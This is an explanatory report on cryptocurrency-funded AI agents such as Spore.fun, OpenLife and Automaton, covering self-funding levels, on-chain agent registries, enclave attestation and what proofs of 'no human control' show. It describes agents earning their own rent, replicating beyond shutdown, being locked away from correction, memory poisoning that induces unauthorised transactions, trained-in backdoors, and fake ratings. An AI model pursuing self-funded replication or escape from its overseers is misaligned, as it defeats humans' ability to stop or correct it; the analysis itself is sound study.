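Nobody seems to have explained why the agent went silent. X restricted automated replies in February, but that was probably too late to be the cause, and it would not have stopped the agent's original posts. The developers may have used the kill switch or stopped maintaining the software, or the program may have crashed.

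The agent may also have run out of money it could spend, despite its balance. Hu and Rong give the wallet's value in dollars but don't say which assets it held. If it held mostly SPORE, its value would have fallen with SPORE's price, to about $6,400 by November 2026. The agent could not have sold much of that to pay rent, since hardly anybody was buying.

### Four levels of self-funding

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe more generally what Spore.fun was trying to do. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that gets and spends its own operating resources without continuing human participation, and they expect agents to approach this in four stages.

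| Level | What the agent can do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks while a human pays for everything | End the process or cancel its credentials |
| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its machine or its rental account |
| 3 | Rent new machines and start copies of itself | Remove copies faster than they appear |
| 4 | Also revise its own code and strategy when conditions change | No single company or person can |

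An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to its costs:

E[R] ≥ C<sub>inf</sub> + C<sub>tool</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>tx</sub> + C<sub>retry</sub>

The costs are model calls, outside tools, the machine and its storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Because *R* is an average over good and bad luck, an agent that meets the condition also needs reserves for bad months.

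Qu and colleagues mention a developer's claim on LinkedIn that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention MiniMax's report that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those model costs would have about $32 a week left for everything else. But the figures come from different systems, the $200 is one person's claim, and a website that pays for posts can close the agent's account.

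Paying for its own machine doesn't protect an agent at the second level if somebody else is the customer. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point, because shutting down the machine or the rental account stops the agent no matter how much money it has. Some services, including OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency, which removes the need for a bank account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that hardware owners list their machines on a blockchain, where agents could bid for them with their own wallets. This would remove the human customer, but the owner could still unplug the machine. The paper presents a design and no measurements of how well it works.

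The third level concerns whether copies appear faster than others disappear. Spore.fun's agents failed at this level, producing 13 descendants in about five months and losing all 13.

Each copy of an agent could keep its earnings in its own wallet, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could keep what it needs and pass part of the surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because developers profit from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents from running or reproducing by withdrawing the money.

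They name four barriers to self-funding. There is little evidence that agents can earn money over long periods, no benchmark measures profit rather than completed tasks, small errors accumulate over long jobs, and agents that revise themselves often break something that used to work. For the first, they cite a test in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. That result is from 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents could earn now, because models have improved a lot since.

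None of these levels requires an enclave. An agent on an ordinary server could earn enough to pay its rent, and even rent new servers, while its operator had a copy of the wallet key.

### What OpenLife's agents earned

OpenLife is the best measurement of an agent's earnings from work. In spring 2026, Masumori and colleagues, artificial life researchers in Japan, gave six agents $600 each. Any agent that ran out of money would stop. The agents had no assigned tasks. They used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had internet access, memory and ways to receive payments.

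None of the agents earned enough to keep running. On 9 May the researchers began paying each agent an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income any of the agents had earned on its own.

They give two reasons for the failure. The agents were much worse at finding useful work than at doing a task they were given. The agents also had few ways to earn money online, because websites expect a person who can verify a phone number. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife on the agent's blog, describes the attempts: one publishing site banned the account, another suspended it, and every bid on a job market for AI agents failed.

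The blog and the paper give different amounts. The blog's $2,370 equals 79 days at $30, so it looks like a budget rather than a record of spending. By the paper's figures, sami would have had roughly $1,100 to spend by then. The blog also counts $50 from a client in the second week, which the paper leaves out, perhaps because the researchers had arranged or assigned the job. Even counting the $50 and using the lower spending figure, sami earned less than 5% of its costs.

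The experiment wasn't designed to prove that no human was in control. The researchers created accounts, repaired faults and could halt any agent. They also removed a default instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation. According to the paper, the makers were supervising all six agents and paying their bills, including sami's, until at least mid-June. This contradicts Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, which presents sami as the one survivor of six agents whose makers "walked away".

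Stronger models might do better. The four that OpenLife used were behind the best ones by the end of 2026. Repeating the experiment with newer models would show how much of the problem was the models' limited ability and how much was barriers to access.

### Automaton

In February 2026 a developer called Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source program for agents that are supposed to cover their own costs with what they earn. Wen's project, Conway Research, describes an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator and says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and can rent machines, buy domain names and pay for its model calls without a human approving each payment.

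Nobody seems to have published a measured income for any automaton. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Fortune Cat claims to be an AI agent that has run for more than 230 hours and has about $7.61 in credits left, though a person could have written the article. That amount would pay for five and a half days on Phala's smallest machine, with no model calls. It is a balance, not an income, and could all be left over from a human's first deposit.

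Humans also have several ways to control an automaton. Wen, who created the automatons, also buys servers for Conway Cloud, the service that hosts them. An automaton checks GitHub for updates, so whoever controls the code there may be able to change the automaton. According to its own description, Fortune Cat runs on a Linux virtual machine. Unless that machine is also an enclave, the people who run the host could read the agent's wallet key.

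ForkLog reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that for now such agents mean "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". OpenLife's experience partly supports this. Its agents began by posting in bulk, but the posts drew little response and at one point were called "slop". The agents made their one sale after turning to writing that was more their own.

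### Work, speculation and gifts

Reports of rich or self-supporting agents often mix up different kinds of money.

| Agent | Money | Where it came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | $50,000 in bitcoin | A gift from Marc Andreessen | Andreessen and Ayrey both acknowledge it |
| Spore.fun's original agent | $114,072 in its wallet | Mostly speculation on its coin, by design | Public ledger |
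| WT3 | $100,000 | Starting capital from the Oasis foundation | Press release |
| sami | $600, then $15 a day | The researchers | Published study |
| sami | $5 | A book sale | Published study |
| sami | $50 | One client | The agent's blog |
| Fortune Cat | $7.61 in credits | Unknown | Its own article |

Only $55 of the income in this table came from work. The large sums came from people who liked an agent, wanted to promote a product, or hoped to sell a coin for more than they paid.

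A payer's control over an agent depends less on the amount paid than on whether the payer can stop paying. An allowance gives the payer power over the agent for as long as it lasts. A single large client has similar power, but a hundred small clients have very little unless they act together. A gift that has already arrived gives the donor no power over the agent, provided nobody outside the enclave has the wallet key.

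Some gifts, though, can give an attacker access to the agent. One of the OpenLife agents, liv, received an API key in an email from a stranger and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the key. An agent that accepts free model calls from a stranger could give that person the powers of a dishonest router. An agent that is short of money has more reason to accept such offers.

### Do token buyers control the agent?

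Buyers of an agent's coin can't read its passwords, post in its name or change its code. But under Spore.fun's rules, they decided as a group which agents survived and which reproduced. Hu and Rong found that hype affected an agent's early prospects more than any of its settings did. Buyers could also influence an agent more directly through their replies, which it read, and Eve's lineage was meant to accept their proposals for its children.

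A single rich buyer could have had more influence than the rules suggest, because it takes far less than $500,000 to give a coin a total value of $500,000. In a common kind of automated market, a pool holds some money and some coins, and the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. To multiply the price by *m*, a buyer has to add

money in the pool × (√*m* − 1)

In November 2026, Solana Compass valued all SPORE coins at $59,917 and reported $15,719 of liquidity. To bring the total value to $500,000, a buyer would have to raise the price to about 8.3 times its level. If SPORE trades in one pool of this kind and the $15,719 counts only the money in it, this would cost about $30,000, or about half as much if the figure also counts the coins. The calculation assumes that none of the 18,669 holders sell as the price rises, which many surely would. But if a coin were new and had few holders,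 the buyer could push its total value above $500,000, then sell the coins back and recover most of the money. An operator could use an anonymous wallet to keep a favourite agent running this way, and every attestation quote would still be valid.

Selling the agent's coin is a less reliable way to pressure it. If a large holder sells, the price falls, but this shrinks the agent's savings only if it keeps them in that coin. An agent that exchanged its early income for something more stable could ignore its buyers until it needed more money.

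A developer who just wants to remove the operator's power over the rent could send money to a wallet whose key only the enclave has, and let the program pay the host from it. The agent wouldn't need a coin or a business. At the prices above, about $1,200 would cover two years for an agent that posts every half hour. The agent would still need a new donation every two years, but anyone could make it.

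## What do on-chain agent registries add?

Before people send rent money to an enclave's wallet, they need to know they have the right address. tee_hee_he's followers had to work it out from a post on X, a link in the project's instructions and an article by Phala. The makers could have edited or deleted the instructions at any time. A stranger dealing with an agent needs one place, which the operator can't quietly edit, to find the agent's identity, attestation and record.

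A public blockchain suits this purpose because anyone can read it and nobody can erase an old entry. The best-known registry of this kind follows ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard titled "Trustless Agents". De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first version in August 2025, and the registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

### Identity, reputation and validation

ERC-8004 consists of three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Each is a contract with its own rules about who can write what. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the identity and reputation rules as they now operate. The validation rules come from Ethereum's published specification.

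| Registry | What an entry holds | Who can write it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token, a link to a file about the agent, and a payment address | Anyone | The token's owner, or operators the owner appoints; the owner can also sell the token |
| Reputation | A number, two labels and an optional link to evidence | Any address except the agent's owner and operators | The reviewer can withdraw a rating, though it stays visible; anyone can add a reply |
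| Validation | A request to check some work, and a score from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner or operator makes the request, and the validator they name answers | The same validator can answer again |

An agent's registration file gives its name, what it does and how to reach it. The file can also list "tee-attestation" among the ways to check the agent, but this is only the operator's own statement, and the registry accepts it without an attestation quote.

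The registry stores a link to the file, so if the file is on an ordinary web server, the operator can still replace it without making a transaction. Operators can rule this out by putting the file on the blockchain itself or on IPFS, a file network where a file's address depends on its contents. Xiong and colleagues found that in May 2026, 27% of identities on the Base blockchain linked to ordinary web addresses.

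The rules for the payment address are stricter. It starts as the owner's address, and the owner can replace it only with a signature from the new wallet, so an operator can't simply list a stranger's wallet. If the owner transfers the identity, the contract clears the address.

The registries' own rules may also change. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, which documents a copy of the contracts for the Filecoin network, describes all three as upgradeable. A checker should therefore find out who can upgrade a registry, just as with an agent. Suzuki's August 2026 agent avoids this problem because nobody can update its rules.

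### Size and status in late 2026

Singh (2026) reports in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, that the standard was still a draft in September 2026. Its identity and reputation registries run on more than twenty networks. The validation registry, which would hold attestation results, isn't among the official registries. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, and Singh reports that its designers had withdrawn it to rework it with enclave developers.

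Registrations have grown quickly, but most do not lead to a working agent. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page on a little-known tracking site, showed about 2.36 million registrations around the end of November. On 30 November the site contacted 2,088 of the web hosts that agents list, and 279 responded normally. The counter in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) has shown 1,172,447 registrations for Ethereum and its related networks alone, of which 87,754 had a valid file.

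### One attested registration, step by step

Because ERC-8004's validation registry isn't in official use, a better example comes from elsewhere on Ethereum. Flashbots designed a system called Flashtestations for block builders, the programs that assemble transactions into blocks. It works like this:

1. The builder program starts in a TDX enclave, from a reproducible build of a particular commit, and generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
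2. The enclave produces a quote that ties the key's address to the program's measurement.
3. The builder submits the quote to a registry contract, which uses a second contract to check it.
4. If the quote passes, the registry lists the address as one that an enclave controls.
5. A policy contract lists the acceptable versions of the code. Other contracts can consult both lists before they rely on anything signed with the key.

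De Rossi and colleagues originally planned a similar process for AI agents. The agent would request validation and name a verifier contract. That contract would check the quote and, if the quote passed, record a score next to the agent's number.

The agent's side chooses the verifier, so an operator could name their own contract, written to give every quote a score of 100. The score means little until the checker has also examined the verifier. If the verifier is a company, someone could bribe it, or it could collude with the agent. *ERC-8294*, a proposed extension, would replace the single verifier with a network of independent ones.

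Putting the quote on a blockchain also gives it a date, which tee_hee_he's quote lacked. If the program had sent the quote to a contract before its first post, the block's timestamp would have shown that the quote came first.

### What does the check cost?

Ethereum charges for each step a contract computes, in units called gas, and limits how much gas a block can use. Checking a quote takes many steps because it involves a chain of certificates and signatures. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* warned that the check can easily exceed the gas limit and recommended checking quotes in batches off the blockchain, using a design the developer was offering. But Flashbots has a contract check its quotes, so the limit doesn't rule out on-chain checks.

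A cheaper method is to check the attestation on ordinary computers and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the check was correct. The contract then verifies only the proof. Espresso, which makes software for other blockchains, estimates that each request costs about 0.3 PROVE, the token of the network that produces the proofs. Users then depend on that network and on the software that checks the attestation.

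The cost applies once per registered key, not once per post or payment, so either method is probably affordable for a long-running agent. An operator who often restarts an agent, with a new key each time, would pay more.

### New code, old quotes and revoked certificates

In Flashbots' design, changing a program's code changes its measurement, and the program generates a new key when it starts. The changed program therefore needs a new registration, and whoever governs the policy contract has to approve the new measurement. Outsiders can see both the registration and the approval.

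An ERC-8004 identity isn't linked to the agent's code, so the operator can change the program and keep the same number and its old ratings. Singh warns that past ratings describe the agent as it was when it was rated. In the same forum thread, *ERC-8004*, a contributor called maceip proposed that each validation result include a hash covering the agent's number, the code measurement, the person who authorised the action, and the input and output. A result for the old code then couldn't be passed off as one for the new code. Other contributors liked the idea, but it is only a proposal.

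A quote can also become unreliable while the code stays the same, for instance when the chip maker revokes a certificate. A contract doesn't detect this automatically. In Flashtestations, anyone can call a function that marks an attestation as invalid. Until someone does, the registry will continue to treat the invalid attestation as valid, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited the contracts.

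Base gives this job to a service of its own. Base runs enclaves on Amazon's cloud that help prove what happened on its blockchain, and a program called the registrar maintains the list of their keys. It removes enclaves that no longer respond and revokes certificates that Amazon has withdrawn. Before it adds a key, Base has it check, among other things, that:

- the key in the attestation matches the address;
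- the enclave isn't in debug mode;
- the certificates lead back to Amazon's root certificate;
- the attestation is recent;
- the attestation contains a value computed from this registry's address and this key's address, so nobody can reuse it for another registry.

This removes bad entries without waiting for a volunteer, but it puts one company in charge. Base describes the registrar's output as self-validating. A dishonest registrar would therefore struggle to add a fake enclave, but it could still leave out a genuine one.

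Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* suggests a third approach, in which a blockchain's many machines check the quote against a public policy and sign a joint verdict. Users who rely on the verdict don't have to follow Intel's security notices, but they do have to trust that most of those machines are honest and that the policy is sound.

None of these checks catches a forged attestation quote with a valid signature. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used such a quote to join a test network and obtain its secret seed.

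### Placeholders and false reputation

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They also collected the linked files, transaction fees, and payments made through x402, a system for small automatic online payments. They found no validation entries, because none of the three networks had a validation registry. So none of the 173,473 registered agents had an attestation result in the official registries, whatever its linked file contained.

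| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
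| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study's abstract calls the services in the second row live, but the count includes any service listed in a file. The share of agents that work is probably even lower. Many identities are placeholders created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all agents.

The researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because strangers can have the same one if, for example, a platform pays its users' fees. The largest groups' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one account funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no transactions afterwards. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder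 wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the network's total.

Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the activity may have been automated, meant to increase the number of ratings with little thought for the scores.

The contract prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this with a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. During the study period, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made any payment of the type x402 uses.

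A single rating can also ruin an average, because the contract allows almost any number as a score. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker submits one rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. This would mislead only people who average ratings from all reviewers. The specification warns against doing that, and the contract requires readers to choose which reviewers to include.

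Capping scores at 100 slows the attack but adds little to its cost. To raise the average of an agent with *n* ratings from *m* to *t*, the attacker then needs *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, raising an agent with ten ratings from an average of 70 to 90 would take 20 more ratings and cost about five cents on Base.

The pattern seems to have continued. By ASPERN's count in late November, ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), a separate study of agents on Ethereum, called early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

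### Does a permanent record make a claim true?

Allen and colleagues object, more basically, that even if every reviewer were honest, a registry would make claims public and permanent without making them accurate. If an operator writes that an agent runs in an enclave, the blockchain will preserve that claim whether or not it is true.

They also doubt that reputation can fill the gap. Reputation favours established agents. Users whose private data leaks may never find out which agent leaked it. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and nobody can reverse a blockchain payment. Reputation systems that work tend to rely on trusted authorities, which a "trustless" registry is supposed to make unnecessary.

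The designers largely accept the point about accuracy. Ethereum's specification says that the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless, but that it does make the evidence public in a common format. The designers expect other people to build systems that rate the reviewers, and they leave checking claims to validators, including ones that verify enclaves.

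That is a reasonable defence of a public noticeboard, but it relies on a validation registry that hadn't launched in 2026 and an expected system for rating reviewers that Xiong and colleagues found didn't exist yet. Until both exist, an operator's claim about an enclave is no better supported on a blockchain than on the operator's website, although the operator would find it harder to deny having made it.

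### Can an entry show that no human has the key?

A registry entry alone can't show that only the agent holds its key, because the entry would look the same if a human had a copy.

A record of a checked attestation quote comes closest to showing that an agent is independent, but somebody still has to read the code that the quote identifies and find out who can approve new versions. The record can also go out of date. If tee_hee_he's makers had registered its quote, the entry would have looked the same before and after the seven-day release.

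The key in the enclave's attestation quote may not be the key that owns the agent's registry entry. Suppose an enclave has sole control of an agent's wallet, but the operator's personal wallet owns the identity token. The operator can't spend the agent's money, but can link the identity to a service that a person runs, or sell the identity with all its ratings. Singh recommends checking whether the owner has changed before trusting an agent's history.

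Developers could close this gap by having the enclave register the agent itself. Someone would first send a little ether to the enclave's new address to cover the fee. The program would then register from that address, becoming the token's first owner. A checker could see that the owner's address matches the one in the quote, but would also have to confirm that the owner hasn't appointed any operators and that the code can't be made to transfer the token at a human's request.

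This is good evidence that a program owns the entry, but it depends on the quote and the code. The identity registry can't supply that evidence, because it accepts any address as an owner, and an ordinary address looks the same whether its key is in an enclave or on somebody's laptop.

A checker can easily tell when a contract owns an agent's identity, because the contract's code is visible on the blockchain. But people may control the contract or the agents whose identities it holds. Xiong and colleagues found 605 identities on Base in a contract belonging to the agent platform Olas, and people can still operate those agents. Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) treats a person or institution as the legal principal even when software makes the payments.

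## What does a proof of no human control establish about an agent?

A valid attestation quote supports the claim that a program with a certain hash started on a certain kind of hardware and wrote a certain key or account name into the report data. Developers want followers to conclude from this that no human can control the agent. But the quote contains nothing about humans, so this conclusion needs further premises, and a checker has to find support for each of them elsewhere.

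### Seven premises

For an agent with a wallet and an X account, the argument needs at least these:

| Premise | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The hardware has kept its secrets | People with access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment have extracted signing keys |
| The measured code gives no human a way in | Few people check, and nobody publicly linked tee_hee_he's image to its source code |
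| Nobody can get into the accounts by another route | X can reset a password, and an email provider can read the reset message |
| The replies come from the model, unselected | A router or provider can rewrite them or discard the ones it dislikes |
| The host doesn't choose which decisions take effect | Whoever runs the machine can block, delay or repeat them |
| Nobody has approved code that leaks the keys, or will | One added line is enough |
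| Nobody who pays the bills uses that power to give orders | The quote doesn't show who rents the machine |

All seven premises have to be true, because a person who wants control needs only one way in. The premise about the code is harder to establish than it looks, because the measurement describes the program as it started, and a bug could let someone take it over later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites an argument by Kil and colleagues that attestation should cover a program's state while it runs, not only at startup.

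Suppose a careful checker is 95% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent of each other. The chance that all seven are true is

0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.70

The 95% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often these premises hold. But small doubts add up quickly. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the checker would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven premises. A single doubtful premise can also greatly reduce confidence in the conclusion. If the checker is 99% sure of six premises but only 60% sure of the seventh, confidence in the conclusion falls to 56%.

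The premises probably aren't independent. A team that was careful with the code was probably careful with the accounts too, and a dishonest operator may have left several ways in. This dependence has a limited effect, because if each premise has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is between 65% and 95% however they are related. A bigger problem is that someone who wants to get in will look for the weakest premise, so a checker shouldn't base the 95% on systems that nobody has tried to attack.

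The remaining 30% is the chance that some human *could* control the agent. The chance that a human has done so is smaller, because many people who could interfere never will.

Grigor and colleagues prove a related result for their VET framework. If a proof about an agent combines proofs about its parts, the whole is secure only against attackers whom every part can resist. Their trading agent, VeriTrade, relies on a notary for the model's answers and on an enclave for its prices. An attacker could forge an answer by corrupting the notary or a price by breaking the enclave, so investors are protected only against people who can do neither.

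The claim that no human controls an asset is easier to support when the ways to control it are fixed and fully known. The ether in an ordinary wallet can be moved only with the wallet's key, so a checker who knows that only the program can use the key has ruled out everyone else. The ways to control an X account aren't fixed, because X can add a new account recovery method at any time.

Developers can also make a narrower claim. Suzuki describes tee_hee_he's arrangement as meaning that no developer can act as the agent during the run. This claim specifies who is locked out, what they can't do and for how long. It depends on four of the premises: the hardware, the code, the accounts and the model's replies. If each premise independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

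### Control by design

The seven premises, even if all true, concern only what people can do after launch. Before launch, the operator chose the model, wrote the prompt, set the goals and decided when to start. Nous Research allows for this in its opening sentence, writing that no human pulls the strings "besides setting up the system" and its security checkpoints.

Even when no human can control an agent any longer, it can still carry out its maker's plan, just as a will decides who gets a house after its writer has died. Nous Research calls any agent without attestation a "sophisticated puppet", but an agent with attestation may still act only as its maker built it to.

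An enclave can even strengthen this kind of control. On an ordinary server, a later administrator could notice a harmful prompt and rewrite it. If nobody can update an enclave agent, even its maker can't correct the instructions they gave it.

Suppose an operator buys 10% of a new coin's supply for $5,000, then writes a prompt that tells an agent to praise the coin in every post and never discuss selling. The operator publishes the code, locks the accounts and the wallet key in an enclave, gives up the right to update the program, and arranges the rent so that nobody can withhold it. Suppose also that all seven premises are true. The agent posts 48 times a day, the price rises tenfold, and the operator sells the coins from a personal wallet for somewhat less than $50,000, because selling pushes the price down.

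The operator did nothing to the agent after launch, yet every post served the operator's plan. The proof was accurate, but followers were wrong if they concluded from it that nobody with a financial interest was behind the posts.

Attestation helps a little in this case. If the prompt is part of the measured software, anyone can read the instruction to praise the coin. But the operator could get similar posts without that instruction, for instance by training the model before launch to favour the coin. The operator could also fill the agent's wallet with the coin and tell the agent to increase its wealth, leaving the model to infer that praise might raise the price.

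*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) claims that, on current evidence, agents that maximise their returns speculate in tokens rather than provide useful services. If so, an operator might not need to mention the coin. But the paper cites a study of tokens issued by AI projects, which people run, so the study reveals little about what a model would choose if left alone.

Spore.fun is the closest real case. Hu and Rong divide its agents' behaviour into what followed directly from the specification and what nobody had expected. Issuing a coin and posting about its price belong to the first group, so the agents would have promoted their coins even without the developers' later patches. Buyers could have known this, because the developers had announced the design in advance.

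Control by design comes in degrees. A fixed script determines every post, while a loosely worded prompt leaves a lot to the model and to the people who talk to it. The maker's influence may also fade. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that keeps running after its owner dies, and argue that new memories, replacement models and market pressure would gradually pull it away from the goal its owner wrote. This is speculation, and such drift wouldn't necessarily free the agent from human influence. When trolls taught a Spore.fun agent to use an insult, some of the developers' influence over its posts passed to the trolls.

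### What "autonomous" means

Much of the confusion about these proofs comes from the word "autonomous". Allen and colleagues distinguish execution autonomy, a running program's resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, from two other things that people use the word for:

- *Intelligence autonomy* means that a system acts on its own perception, learning and experience and doesn't strictly follow rules fixed in advance.
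- *Automation* means that a program can trade or pay without a human approving each step.

Truth Terminal had some intelligence autonomy, because nobody wrote its sentences beforehand, but no execution autonomy, because Andy Ayrey decided what was published. A simple Ethereum contract that releases money on a fixed date has execution autonomy but no intelligence autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet adds only automation, and Allen and colleagues point out that an ordinary financial service can also provide this.

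Hu and colleagues use the words differently. They call an agent autonomous if it can perceive, decide and act toward its goals without continuous human oversight, even if somebody could take control of it, and sovereign if it governs its own resources and behaviour and no higher power can override its decisions. An agent whose operator has the password but never looks at the account is autonomous in this sense but not sovereign. tee_hee_he wasn't sovereign either, since its makers could unplug it and X could suspend its account.

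Hardly any agent will ever be completely sovereign. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, so that an agent is more sovereign the harder it is for anyone to interfere with the infrastructure it runs on. However, the paper overstates how sovereign existing agents are. It claims that even the deployer of Spore.fun's agents can't terminate them, although the developers had a kill switch.

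*Sovereign Agents* also borrows the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, which is a right that others recognise, and control, which can rest on force or technology alone. An enclave can give an agent control, but its authority depends on recognition by other people. During its first week, tee_hee_he had day-to-day control of its X account but no authority over it, because X didn't recognise a program as the owner.

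Qu and colleagues set a different standard for their self-sovereign agents, which must earn their own upkeep, move between machines and adapt to change. Even these agents can work for someone, for instance by passing part of their surplus to their developer. Hu and Fangting likewise describe sovereign agents whose owner sets the objective and "harvests the surplus".

An enclave affects some of these properties and not others:

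| Property | What an enclave changes |
|---|---|
| Intelligence autonomy | Nothing |
| Automation | Nothing; a wallet or an ordinary payment service provides it |
| Acting without continuous oversight | Nothing |
| Execution autonomy | Makes tampering harder, but the host can still stop the program or block its messages |
| Sovereignty | Can lock out the operator, but not the host, the platform or an outside model provider |
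| Self-sovereignty | Can keep the agent's money from the operator, but doesn't help the agent earn, move or adapt |

When Nous Research called tee_hee_he "fully-autonomous", its evidence concerned the fourth and fifth rows of the table, but readers could easily have taken the phrase as a claim about the first row.

### Independence and trustworthiness

Hu and colleagues define trustworthiness as the likelihood that a system will consistently behave as people expect. Independence from the operator is a different property. A program moved from an enclave to a laptop whose owner never interferes will behave the same way if the model and the messages it receives are the same. A program that lies or loses money in the enclave would therefore do so on the laptop too, and the enclave proves only that the operator isn't the cause.

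A proof that no human controls an agent doesn't establish that the agent is honest. A language model can produce false statements without any human's help, and an enclave will publish them unaltered, though one developer told Hu and colleagues that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". *AI Identity* (2026) notes more generally that an enclave runs whatever code it receives and can't verify that the intent behind the code was legitimate.

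*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes an experiment that ran an agent in an enclave with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's answers before users see them. Each answer came with a quote proving that the guardrail had run. In tests, the proof exposed all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code and all 100 attempts to alter an answer. The guardrails were much less reliable, with one catching only 54% of unsafe content and another 81% of false statements. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail to get misleading financial advice past it, and the advice would still carry a valid proof.

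Inspecting the model doesn't solve this. Allen and colleagues note that even people with a model's weights have no generally effective way to find a back door that somebody trained into it.

A proof of no human control doesn't establish that an agent has good judgement. Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should stop at stop signs. A trusted computer can certify that the car's program produced a given output from a given camera image, but it can't certify that the program recognises stop signs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same reasoning to funding decisions. Attestation can show that the approved model scored an application by the approved criteria, but if the model is poor or the criteria are flawed, the system will produce bad evaluations with valid proofs.

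A proof of no human control doesn't establish that an agent is neutral. An enclave can prevent an operator from favouring a friend after launch, but it doesn't remove preferences that the model learned in training or that the operator wrote into the prompt. A grant system that always prefers a certain style of proposal is biased, even though it may look fair because it applies the same preference to everyone.

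**Safety with money.** Another person Hu and colleagues interviewed argued that because agents hold the keys, a token "won't be dumped". This is true only of tokens in the agent's own wallet, and only if the agent chooses not to sell them. The operator can still sell tokens from a personal wallet, as in the example above. Strangers without the key can also trick the agent into moving its money. Allen and colleagues describe research in which small changes to the memory of ElizaOS agents could induce them to make unauthorised transactions. An enclave would stop the host from editing that memory directly, but the agent could still read a stranger's post and remember it.

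**Freedom of will.** Nous Research ends its announcement by calling AIs "genuine subjects" that make decisions based on their own values. Whether a language model can be such a subject depends on how the model works, so neither running it in an enclave nor producing an attestation quote can make it one. An enclave can at most prevent others from overriding the model's choices.

Even if a proof shows that people can't stop an agent, they may still be legally responsible for launching it. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents, for example, holds organisations legally accountable for what their agents do, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*.

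An agent may behave well even if nobody can switch it off, and it may also misbehave while humans still can. The essay *on the loose* discusses agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It calls them rogue but not sovereign, because they hadn't copied their weights or tried to obtain replacement computers.

Some researchers want to attest behaviour directly. *Attestation is All You Need* proposes a system for AI agents on high-performance computers that checks whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Users would learn more from this check than from a hash. But somebody has to write the limits, which is much easier for a defined computing job than for an X account that is supposed to be honest and interesting.

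### Why the modest claim is still worth having

Operator independence is still useful, because a proof that rules out theft and impersonation by the operator addresses a threat that people already face. The operator often has the easiest access to an agent's money and a strong motive to misuse its name. The allegations that Grigor and colleagues collected are about developers impersonating their agents or influencing them to advertise tokens, not about models developing plans of their own.

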